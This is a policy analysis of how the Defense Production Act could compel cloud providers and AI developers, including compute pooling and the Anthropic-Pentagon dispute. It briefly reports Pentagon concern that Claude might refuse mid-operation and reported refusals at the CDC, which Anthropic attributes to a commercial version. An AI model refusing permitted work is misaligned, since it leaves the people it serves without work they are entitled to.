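A provider may not reject a rated order just because it is fully booked with commercial customers. If it cannot meet the delivery date even after displacing those customers, it must reject the order as written, name the earliest date it can meet and offer to accept the order for that date. It must do the same if a new DO order would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted.

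The provider may also refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or if the provider does not supply the service. The Defense Department could avoid much of the argument over terms by using an existing joint contract, worth up to $9 billion, that has allowed it to buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022.

A company may also reject an order for something it produces only for its own use, as long as it has sold none of it in the previous two years. A developer that built a data center for its own models and never rented it out could refuse an order on this ground. SpaceXAI probably could not, because it has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A company that has sold some of its output must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share that it sold. Ordinary rated orders therefore easily cover the computing power that big cloud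 companies rent out, but they may not cover the machines a company keeps for its own advertising systems and research.

This protection comes from the Commerce regulation, not the act. Under the act, the president can require performance from anyone he finds capable of it. Commerce could direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject, and could also rewrite the exemption.

After accepting the order, the provider has to rearrange its schedule only as far as the delivery date requires. If it has 30,000 idle accelerators, it must take another 20,000 from unrated customers. The regulation does not rank those customers, so a hospital has the same standing as a company that makes advertising videos. The provider can choose between them based on its contracts, revenue or preferences. If the agency cares who loses service, it needs to work that out with the provider in advance or ask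 Commerce for a directive.

When two DO-rated orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first, or the one received first if the dates are the same. This rule works tolerably for aircraft parts but may work poorly for computing, because a routine order due on Monday would come before a far more important one due on Tuesday. Commerce can reschedule the orders, but someone has to notice the problem and ask.

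The provider must pass the rating on to its suppliers. If it needs optical cables, network switches or 10,000 accelerators rented from a smaller cloud company, it places rated orders for them, and those suppliers do the same with their own suppliers. One order to a cloud company can therefore delay deliveries to a cable manufacturer's other customers. The provider may not use the rating to buy more than the job needs or to get deliveries earlier than it needs them.

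### Customers who lose their place

In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics told doctors to expect a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease, and the shortage lasted into the spring. Rated orders for COVID-19 vaccines had taken up capacity at Catalent, the contract manufacturer that produced the drug. Much like a cloud provider, Catalent owned production lines that many companies shared. The government had good reason to want vaccines first, but neither Horizon nor the patients who went without the drug had any part in the decision.

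Section 707 of the act protects a company from liability for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with the order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In return, the company may not charge the government higher prices or impose different terms than it does for comparable work.

The best-known test came from the Vietnam War. McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military orders had diverted parts and labor. Eastern sued and won about $25 million at trial. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 1976 and held that officials' informal requests for priority, as well as written orders, could excuse the delay. A cloud provider that acts on an official's urgent phone call therefore has some protection, although a written order would make its case much simpler.

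Section 707's protection has limits. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange wanted the government to reimburse them for settling with veterans. The Supreme Court refused, finding that section 707 gives a company a defense against claims but does not promise that the government will pay its losses. The section also protects a provider's displaced customers less clearly than the provider itself. If the provider takes 20,000 accelerators from an AI developer to fill a government order, and the developer then fails its own customers, the developer has not itself complied with any order. It could argue that its failure resulted indirectly from the provider's compliance, but it would be wise to have a clause in its contracts covering government action.

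Willfully refusing an order carries the same modest penalties as refusing to answer a section 705 survey. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defies one risks contempt, which is a much more serious threat to a large business. A company that thinks an order causes it exceptional hardship can ask Commerce for an adjustment and then appeal, but it normally has to comply while it waits.

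### The ventilator order to General Motors

On March 27, 2020, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the health secretary to require General Motors to accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. It is probably the most famous use of Title I in recent decades, and it shows how much work remains after the president signs a directive.

The memorandum did not set the number of ventilators, the price or the delivery date. The secretary had to decide how many were needed, and his department then had to agree on a contract. On April 8, 12 days after the memorandum, the department announced a contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489 million, or about $16,300 each. Around 6,000 were due by the start of June and the rest by the end of August. General Motors built them in Kokomo, Indiana, with Ventec, a small manufacturer that owned the design, and finished roughly on schedule.

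The order was less of a test of the law than its fame suggests. General Motors had never made a ventilator, so it might have had grounds to reject the order because it did not supply that product. But the company did not want to reject it, having announced its work with Ventec a week earlier and started preparing the factory. It also did not have to choose between the government and its car buyers, because the pandemic had already closed its North American plants. It is harder to say how far the government can push an unwilling company to change its product, and that question matters more for AI models than for computing time.

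The order therefore suggests that the government could obtain compute quickly, but not that it could do so without conflict. Twelve days was fast for a contract of that size, and a cloud provider could start sooner because its machines already exist. But a provider would seldom have the equivalent of an idle factory, so the government would be asking it to take working machines away from paying customers, which is closer to Catalent's experience.

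### When priority is not enough

Priority works well when the government needs a modest share of the supply, but badly when several agencies together want more than there is. Each agency can put a DO rating on its orders, so the rating no longer separates urgent work from the rest. Officials can move some programs up to DX, but then the other agencies will ask for DX too.

Allocation deals with this by fixing the amounts. The Commerce regulation provides for three forms, shown here with invented examples.

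| Form | What it does | Example with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that it has not yet received | A provider must keep 200,000 accelerators free from June 1. |
| Directive | Makes a company do something or stop doing it | A provider must move its accelerators in Ohio from ad ranking to repairing hospital software. |
| Allotment | Sets the most that anyone may use for a stated purpose | The Energy Department may use up to 500 million accelerator-hours for weapons research this quarter. |

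A set-aside is the natural first step toward a pool because it lets the government reserve machines before it knows exactly which jobs they will run, whereas a rated order needs a buyer, a quantity and a date. The government could also use a directive to start or stop a job.

Under its own rules, Commerce should use allocation only if priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must draw up a plan describing the shortage, the goal and the companies it intends to cover. It should also ensure that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. In the three-company pool, A releases half its compute and C releases 30 percent. A would have an obvious complaint, and officials would need to show that the difference came from the essential services each company runs and not from lobbying.

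Under section 101(b), the government may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the president makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the normal market enough to create "appreciable hardship". Under the 2012 order, the head of the responsible department makes these findings and sends them to the president for approval.

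In practice, this requirement is easy to meet. On March 18, 2020, Trump made the finding for medical supplies, including protective equipment and ventilators, in a single sentence of an executive order. Courts are generally reluctant to second-guess a president's judgment about what national defense requires.

A company would have better arguments about when the condition applies. Section 101(b) mentions only a "material", while the allocation power in section 101(a) covers materials, services and facilities. Government lawyers could argue that cloud computing is a service, so the government can allocate it among users without making any finding. The company could answer that the act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that the 2012 order treats section 101(b) as covering "applicable services". The company's argument is probably stronger, and a careful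 administration would make the finding anyway because doing so would take little effort.

It is also unclear how large an allocation must be before it controls "general distribution". Reserving part of three companies' computing capacity for 90 days looks more like a large purchase. A rule that every cloud provider must hold back a fifth of its accelerators would be much closer to controlling the market.

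### Has anyone used allocation since the Cold War?

The government used its allocation power in 2020, and that allocation was still in force when Baker was writing. Yet Baker dates the power's last use to the Korean War, and others date it to the end of the Cold War.

On April 3, 2020, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to keep scarce medical supplies in the country. Within days, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a rule under section 101 that barred the export of certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without its approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it, keep it for domestic use or buy it with a rated order. FEMA soon exempted some regular exporters, such as manufacturers that had sold at least 80 percent of their American output in the United States over the previous year. It kept the rule until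 mid-2021.

FEMA presented its 2020 rule on mask exports as a use of the allocation power, and the word "allocation" is in the rule's title. On a plain reading, then, the government has used the power since the Cold War, despite claims to the contrary. But it does not seem to have used Title I since the Korean War to divide the whole supply of an industrial product among competing domestic users. FEMA stopped masks at the border, but it did not decide how many each hospital should get. An export ban on accelerators, or an order to stop serving foreign customers for a month, would resemble the 2020 rule. Running a pool among several agencies would be far more complicated, and the useful experience with that is about 75 years old.

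### The Controlled Materials Plan

In 1942 a top priority rating no longer guaranteed an order any steel, because the American armed forces had given high ratings to too many orders. Factories received some of the parts for many weapons but had all the parts they needed for too few. In November the War Production Board, which ran the war economy, announced the Controlled Materials Plan, designed mainly by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. The plan was in full operation by July 1943.

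The plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminum. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, and a fairly small number of mills produced them, so officials could use them to control most war production without a separate scheme for each component.

Each quarter, claimant agencies worked out how much metal their programs would need. These agencies included the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships) and an office that represented civilians. A committee of the War Production Board compared the total with the expected supply, cut programs until they fit within it and gave each claimant an allotment. The claimants divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed portions down to subcontractors. A contractor that wanted steel had to charge the order against its allotment and include the allotment number with the order to the mill.

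The Board allotted metal directly to manufacturers of standard goods that many programs used, such as bearings and small motors. Otherwise, a bearing maker would have had to collect tiny allotments from hundreds of customers.

The government revived the plan under the DPA in July 1951 for the Korean War and ended it in mid-1953. It continued to rate military orders under successor systems, which became the current Commerce system in 1984.

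Compute has the same two features that made the plan workable. Nearly every AI project needs accelerators, and five companies own most of them. But unlike steel, which mills could store until it was needed, accelerator time is lost if nobody uses it. Computing jobs are also tied to particular kinds of chip, whereas steel came in standard grades that any competent factory could work.

### Dividing 3.7 billion hours among three agencies

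Companies A, B and C pool 1.72 million H100-equivalents, which provide about 3.7 billion accelerator-hours over 90 days (2,160 hours). An accelerator-hour is one H100-equivalent running for an hour. A supplies about 2.16 billion of these hours, B about 1.04 billion and C about 0.52 billion.

Suppose three agencies ask for 5.0 billion. The Defense Department wants 2.2 billion for intelligence and planning, Homeland Security wants 1.6 billion to repair the software of power companies and hospitals, and the Energy Department wants 1.2 billion for research at its laboratories. When asked how much of this cannot wait 90 days, they answer 1.4, 1.2 and 0.3 billion, respectively.

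The simplest solution is to give every agency 74 percent of its claim. Another is to cover the urgent work first, hold back 0.3 billion hours for unexpected needs, and divide the remaining 0.5 billion in proportion to what each agency still wants.

| Agency | Claim | Urgent part | Same cut for all | Urgent work first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Homeland Security | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
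| Energy | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Reserve | | | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total, in billions of hours | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

With the same cut for all, Homeland Security gets slightly less than it urgently needs, while the Energy Department gets almost three times what it urgently needs. Agencies can also gain by exaggerating their claims. If the Energy Department had doubled its claim to 2.4 billion hours, its share would have risen to 1.43 billion, and Defense's would have dropped to 1.31 billion, below what it urgently needs.

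The second method also has a weakness, because every agency will soon learn to call all its work urgent. Someone other than the claimants has to check the claims. Commerce is the obvious candidate because its regulation covers compute and it would have no large claim of its own in this example. It could ask each agency for a list of jobs, measure how much compute those jobs use in the first week or two, and take back unused hours.

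Timing matters as much as the totals. If Defense spreads its 1.59 billion hours evenly over the quarter, it uses about 740,000 accelerators at a time. If it spends the first month preparing and uses the same hours in the remaining 60 days, it needs 1.1 million. The other two agencies are using about 840,000 between them, so total demand would be 1.94 million, more than the 1.72 million in the pool. A quarterly allotment was good enough for steel, but one for compute would need at least a weekly schedule.

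The pool would also deliver less than 3.7 billion hours of work on certain jobs. At the 70 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a training run spread over all three companies would get only 2.6 billion hours' worth. If the Energy Department's research includes a large training run, that run should go entirely to A, and Homeland Security's many small repair jobs can go to B and C. Commerce would then issue set-aside orders to the three companies for their shares, and the agencies would place rated orders against the reserved capacity.

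### Paying for new capacity under Title III

Title III provides financial support. In April 2026, Trump signed a series of determinations under it for energy projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of them found natural gas pipelines, processing, storage and liquefied natural gas capacity essential to national defense. Such a determination does not require a gas company to serve a data center before a fertilizer plant, and a similar one for compute would not reallocate accelerators between users.

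Congress also keeps more control over this money than over Title I orders. If purchases and subsidies to fix one industrial shortage exceed $50 million in total, the act normally requires Congress to pass a law approving them. Presidents can waive such requirements in some circumstances. Trump did so when he invoked Title III for oil in October 2026, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Appropriations are a firmer limit. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic.

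Before a crisis, the government could use Title III to promise to buy several years of computing time from a new data center, on condition that defense work goes first in an emergency. It would then have priority by contract and would not need to impose it on an unwilling company during the crisis.

### An act that keeps expiring

The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the DPA's temporary parts since 1950. It also counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

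The act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress ended the lapse on November 12 with *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which extended the act to January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then extended it to September 30, 2026. H.R. 6500, a temporary funding law, extended it again. Section 2004 of the bill, as printed in Congress's record on September 1, moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026, and makes no other change to the act. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

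Without another extension, the government loses the power to issue new orders under Title I after December 11. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to pass full-year funding, another temporary law running perhaps into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two, though a lapse was also possible. The defense authorization act had rescued the DPA a year earlier, but by mid-November its own future was uncertain because control of both chambers was about to change, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

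Four sections do not expire:

- section 104, which limits the use of the act for wage and price controls;
- section 707, the liability shield;
- section 708, on agreements among competitors;
- section 721, the basis for government review of foreign investments.

Section 707 remains in effect after the act lapses, so it still protects companies that carried out orders while the act was in force. The expiry clause also preserves contracts and other obligations the government made under the act before the lapse, and a general federal law preserves penalties for earlier violations. A cloud provider halfway through a rated contract would therefore still have to perform it, and the government would still have to pay.

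The priority rating on that contract might not survive a lapse. The provider could argue that it must still do the work but no longer has to put it ahead of other customers' work. The government would reply that priority was one of the terms the provider accepted. If the provider kept displacing other customers, they might claim that it was no longer complying with a valid order and had lost its protection from liability. An agency that expects a lapse can reduce the risk by writing the start date, capacity and priority into the contract.

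For new orders, the government would have to turn to older laws, as President George H. W. Bush did by executive order in January 1991, during the 1990–91 lapse that overlapped with the Gulf War. One of these laws, the Selective Service Act, lets the president place priority orders for the armed forces. But it refers to "articles or materials", and a court might decide that time on a cloud provider's computers is neither. The act also would not cover an order to protect hospitals and banks, so a lapse during a cyberattack would hamper the civilian response more than the military one.

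### What H.R. 7688 would change

The pending reform bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 30, 2031, which would at least end the series of short extensions. In the version that the House committee approved, the U.S. Congress' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I would require a declared emergency only for control of the civilian market, so the government could still issue ordinary rated orders without one.

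Under the bill, the president could control the civilian market for up to a year, and could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. A 90-day pool would be well within that limit. The bill would also delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that an order would have to be necessary for national defense. That might help a company in court, although judges would probably still accept most of what a president called necessary. The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

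A less prominent clause, which could matter more to AI companies, would let officials waive or revise the Title I regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies and minerals. Those regulations give companies 15 days to answer an order and exempt machines that a company keeps for its own use. If accelerators or cloud services count as critical technologies, a department could suspend both protections during an emergency, when companies would most want them.

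## How far an order to an AI company can reach

Time on an accelerator fits the DPA's priority and allocation powers fairly well, because one hour on a given type of machine is much like another. A model fits less well, because its developer sells access on terms that forbid some uses, trains it to refuse some requests, and usually keeps the weights to itself. The more of these choices an order overrides, the weaker the government's legal position becomes. Officials have not publicly used Title I to impose any such order on a frontier developer, so this analysis relies on the act's text, Commerce's regulation and court cases about other laws.

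The examples in the table are invented.

| Demand | Example | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Faster access to an existing service | A developer must answer the Navy's requests before those of its business customers. | Strong |
| Access without the usage limits | The developer must drop the clause that forbids use in autonomous weapons. | Contested |
| A retrained model | The developer must train a version that no longer refuses to choose targets. | Doubtful |
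| A copy of the weights | The developer must deliver the weights to a government laboratory. | Doubtful, but better if the laboratory only runs the model |
| Compute for a competitor | A developer must give up 200,000 accelerators to a rival. | Fairly good if a cloud provider owns them, weak if the developer owns them and uses them only for itself |

### Faster access to an existing service

The government would rely on the priority power in section 101(a). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established and notes that agencies regularly use it for defense procurement, including software and IT services. A developer would sell the government the same product it sells other customers, but deliver it sooner.

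The company's best argument against an order applies to models it has not released. Developers test new models internally before selling them, and officials might want the newest one most in an emergency. An ordinary rated order does not cover items a company makes only for its own use, and the company could argue that an unreleased model is such an item. Commerce could still direct the company to accept the order, but that would not be a routine step.

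Asking a company to cooperate may be quicker than ordering it to. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It did so while suing the government over another matter.

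### Can an order cover something a company does not sell?

The other four demands raise an older dispute over whether the act can force a company to make something it has never made. Section 101(a) lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a defense contract to accept it. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA have read this broadly enough to cover such orders. Baker disagrees. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he writes that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The ventilator order of 2020 did not settle the dispute, because General Motors was willing to make the ventilators.

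Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR 700.13(c), a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", which fits Baker's narrow reading. But the regulation also lets Commerce direct otherwise, so the department evidently thinks it could require a company to accept such an order. A company would answer that a department cannot use a regulation to expand the powers Congress gave it. That argument has been stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

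A developer would also cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before they let the executive use a law for something of vast economic or political importance. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three. The law he had relied on let him "regulate" imports in an emergency but did not mention tariffs. A developer could argue that the DPA likewise mentions services and facilities but not rewriting an AI model.

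The tariff ruling gives a developer limited help. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The government would also argue that the doctrine has little place in national security. And as Rozenshtein points out, the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorized some compulsion. A court would have to decide how far that authorization extends. It clearly covers priority for an existing product, but its application to each of the remaining demands is less clear.

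### The same model without its usage limits

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Suppose an order required the company to supply Claude without those limits.

The government would say that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, and was changing only the contract. It could rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them, so the order is for a product it does not supply. It could also cite the rule that lets a company reject a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", though Commerce can override that rule too.

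Facts from the later litigation help both sides. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Removing them would therefore not change the model, which favors the government. But every version of the military policy had contained both limits, which makes them look like regularly established terms. Commercial customers also faced more restrictions than the Pentagon did, so it would be hard to argue that the company treated the government worse than its other buyers.

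Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but thinks the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

The company could also respond that an order changing one buyer's contract terms is not an allocation, because allocation means dividing something scarce and such an order does not divide anything. Commerce's regulation reserves allocation for needs that priority orders cannot meet. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from", which government lawyers would find awkward to explain in a case about scarcity.

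### A retrained model

A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them after a contract clause is dropped. The government might therefore order the developer to train a different version.

The government's best argument is that the act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which its lawyers could say covers retraining. The developer would reply that a retrained model is a new product. The court record supports this for Claude, which Anthropic cannot update like ordinary software and changes by training a new model to replace the old one. The government might answer that companies often adjust a finished model with some further training, and that arms makers are used to changing a design when the customer asks.

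The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order and said the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act, which expressly grants a power to compel, but that courts might still be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

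An order to retrain a model also raises a First Amendment question. If a developer's decisions about what its model will and will not say resemble an editor's choices, the order makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could answer that a model on a classified network is a tool for soldiers and has no public audience. No court has decided whether training a model is speech.

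Even a lawful order might produce a poor model, because key researchers would be free to resign and those who stayed might do the work badly. Officials would have trouble proving that the bad work was deliberate.

### A copy of the weights

With a copy of the weights, a government laboratory could retrain the model itself and would no longer need an order compelling the developer to do it.

The act defines "materials" to include products and the technical information that goes with their use. The government could argue that the weights are one or the other and order the developer to sell a copy. The developer would reply that it sells the use of its model and has never sold the weights. It would add that handing over a permanent copy of its most valuable secret is much closer to a taking than to a sale, and that the president can no longer use the act to take property because Congress let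 its requisition power lapse. Whether other laws permit a taking, and what the government would have to pay for it, are separate questions about requisition.

How far an order could reach would depend a good deal on what the government wanted the model for. Anthropic already supplies Claude to the Pentagon or its main contractors for use on systems where the company cannot alter the model or shut it down. An order for another copy under the same license would be close to the existing service. An order for a copy that officials could open, change or give to another developer would require something new, and in that case the developer has the better argument.

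President Biden's 2023 order is the only precedent under the Defense Production Act, and it is a weak one. It required developers to report who held their model weights and how they protected them, but not to hand over the weights.

### Compute for a competitor

This is the transfer in the *AI 2027* scenario. Government lawyers could defend it by citing the word "facilities" in the allocation power and the Controlled Materials Plan, under which officials sent metal to some factories and withheld it from others. A developer that lost its machines would argue that the order was really a requisition. It could also cite the exemption for things a company makes only for its own use, and Commerce's rule against taking a disproportionate share from one company.

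Ordinary rated orders may give the government a simpler route. Suppose the Defense Department gives Developer A a rated contract to train a military model. A needs 200,000 accelerators, so it passes the rating on in an order to a cloud provider. The provider has no idle machines, so it displaces unrated customers, including Developer B, A's main rival. The government has issued no order to B, and each step follows the normal rules.

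A can use the rating only for what the contract requires, so B could object if the contract looked like a pretext for building A's commercial models. The route also fails if B owns its machines and has never rented them out. The government would then have to use the much less tested allocation power or look for a law that lets it take over a data center.

### How the Anthropic dispute reached an ultimatum

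American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By July 2025, Anthropic had passed an 18-month security review and signed a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other things. The Pentagon had accepted the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

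In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon AI contract within 180 days.

On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to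 reconcile, because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He also said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. He cited no DPA order, and the government never issued one.

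### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answer

The Pentagon's main objection was to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. According to the Maryland radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits ruled out little that the Pentagon planned to do. But according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander can reasonably object to depending on such a call.

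Michael also feared that Claude might fail or refuse in the middle of an operation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals in 2025, and an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned a military use of Claude. In a November 2026 CNBC interview, relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the department's suppliers, which include weapons makers, could not use Claude for the work they do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported him. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stressed the uncertainty that results when the maker of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

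Anthropic said that its models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. It explained that the CDC had been using a commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to the military operation and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

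Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Worries about a model's reliability are a fair reason to choose another supplier, but not a good reason to use the Defense Production Act, because the Pentagon would gain little by forcing a company to supply a model it expects to refuse orders.

### Two courts reach opposite results

In early March, the Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the Pentagon had misused one of the laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers sabotage by an "adversary".

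The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show hostile intent, and that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

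The courts also disagreed about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model before use. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning would apply to almost any developer, since they all train their own models, and Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to drop its limits.

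Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. News coverage up to early December showed no decision. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the second law, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

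Neither case tested the DPA. Hegseth threatened to use it but never did, and Lin cited the threat only as evidence against the Pentagon, reasoning that officials who had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security could not really have feared sabotage.

### The report about Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The *Washington Post* then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage to bring him back. One of the three, an administration official, said the government could use the act to make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which might have reduced its profits.

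A Pentagon official, also unnamed, denied to Cook that the conversations took place or that Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael made any such proposal. It is unclear whether anyone conveyed the idea to Nvidia or whether it reached Trump or Vice President Vance, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays the *Post*'s account. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Trump says he persuaded the board himself, but that does not show that he mentioned the act.

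The act does not expressly let the government choose a company's executives. If the armed forces needed more chips, officials could issue rated orders for them, but that need would not depend on who ran Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute told the *Post* that the act did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts and that export controls would be more effective. If the *Post*'s account is right, officials were considering a lawful kind of order for a purpose the act does not mention.

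### How a company would contest an order

A company would probably first reject the order in writing on one of the grounds in Commerce's regulation. If Commerce told it to accept anyway, open refusal would be risky because a willful violation is a crime. According to Rozenshtein, Bullock thinks the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which can suspend a government order within days.

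The judge would consider how likely the company was to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and how a pause would affect the public. The two Anthropic cases show how unpredictable the result is. Lin granted temporary relief on March 26, 17 days after the company sued. On April 8 the appeals court refused it on much the same facts. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. A court might well reason as the appeals court did if it were asked to suspend a DPA order during a war or a large cyberattack.

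The early ruling could decide the matter in practice. Lin took 171 days to reach a final judgment and the appeals court took 200, so a 90-day pool would have ended before either. Much would depend on what the order demands. A judge may be more willing to pause an order that makes a developer share its weights, because the developer cannot take them back once someone else has copied them. If a cloud provider loses customers because of a rated order, money can make up most of the loss.

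### Why a doubtful threat can work

A company might give in to a demand even if it expects to win in court. In a hypothetical case, complying would cost a developer a one-time $100 million. If it refuses, officials exclude it from government work for the six months the case takes, and it loses $400 million that it can't recover. Refusing would then cost more than complying, even if the developer were certain to win.

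The sums at stake can be larger. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon agreement itself was worth at most $200 million.

The DPA's fines are small, and although a willful violation can also bring up to a year in prison, a company that complies under protest avoids that risk. A threat to use the DPA therefore gets much of its force from other powers, one of which the September ruling strengthened. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the supply-chain law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its aims. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic also warned that companies could be punished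 for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). An official who doubts that he can compel a developer under Title I can instead threaten to exclude it under the supply-chain law, which does not require the developer's cooperation.

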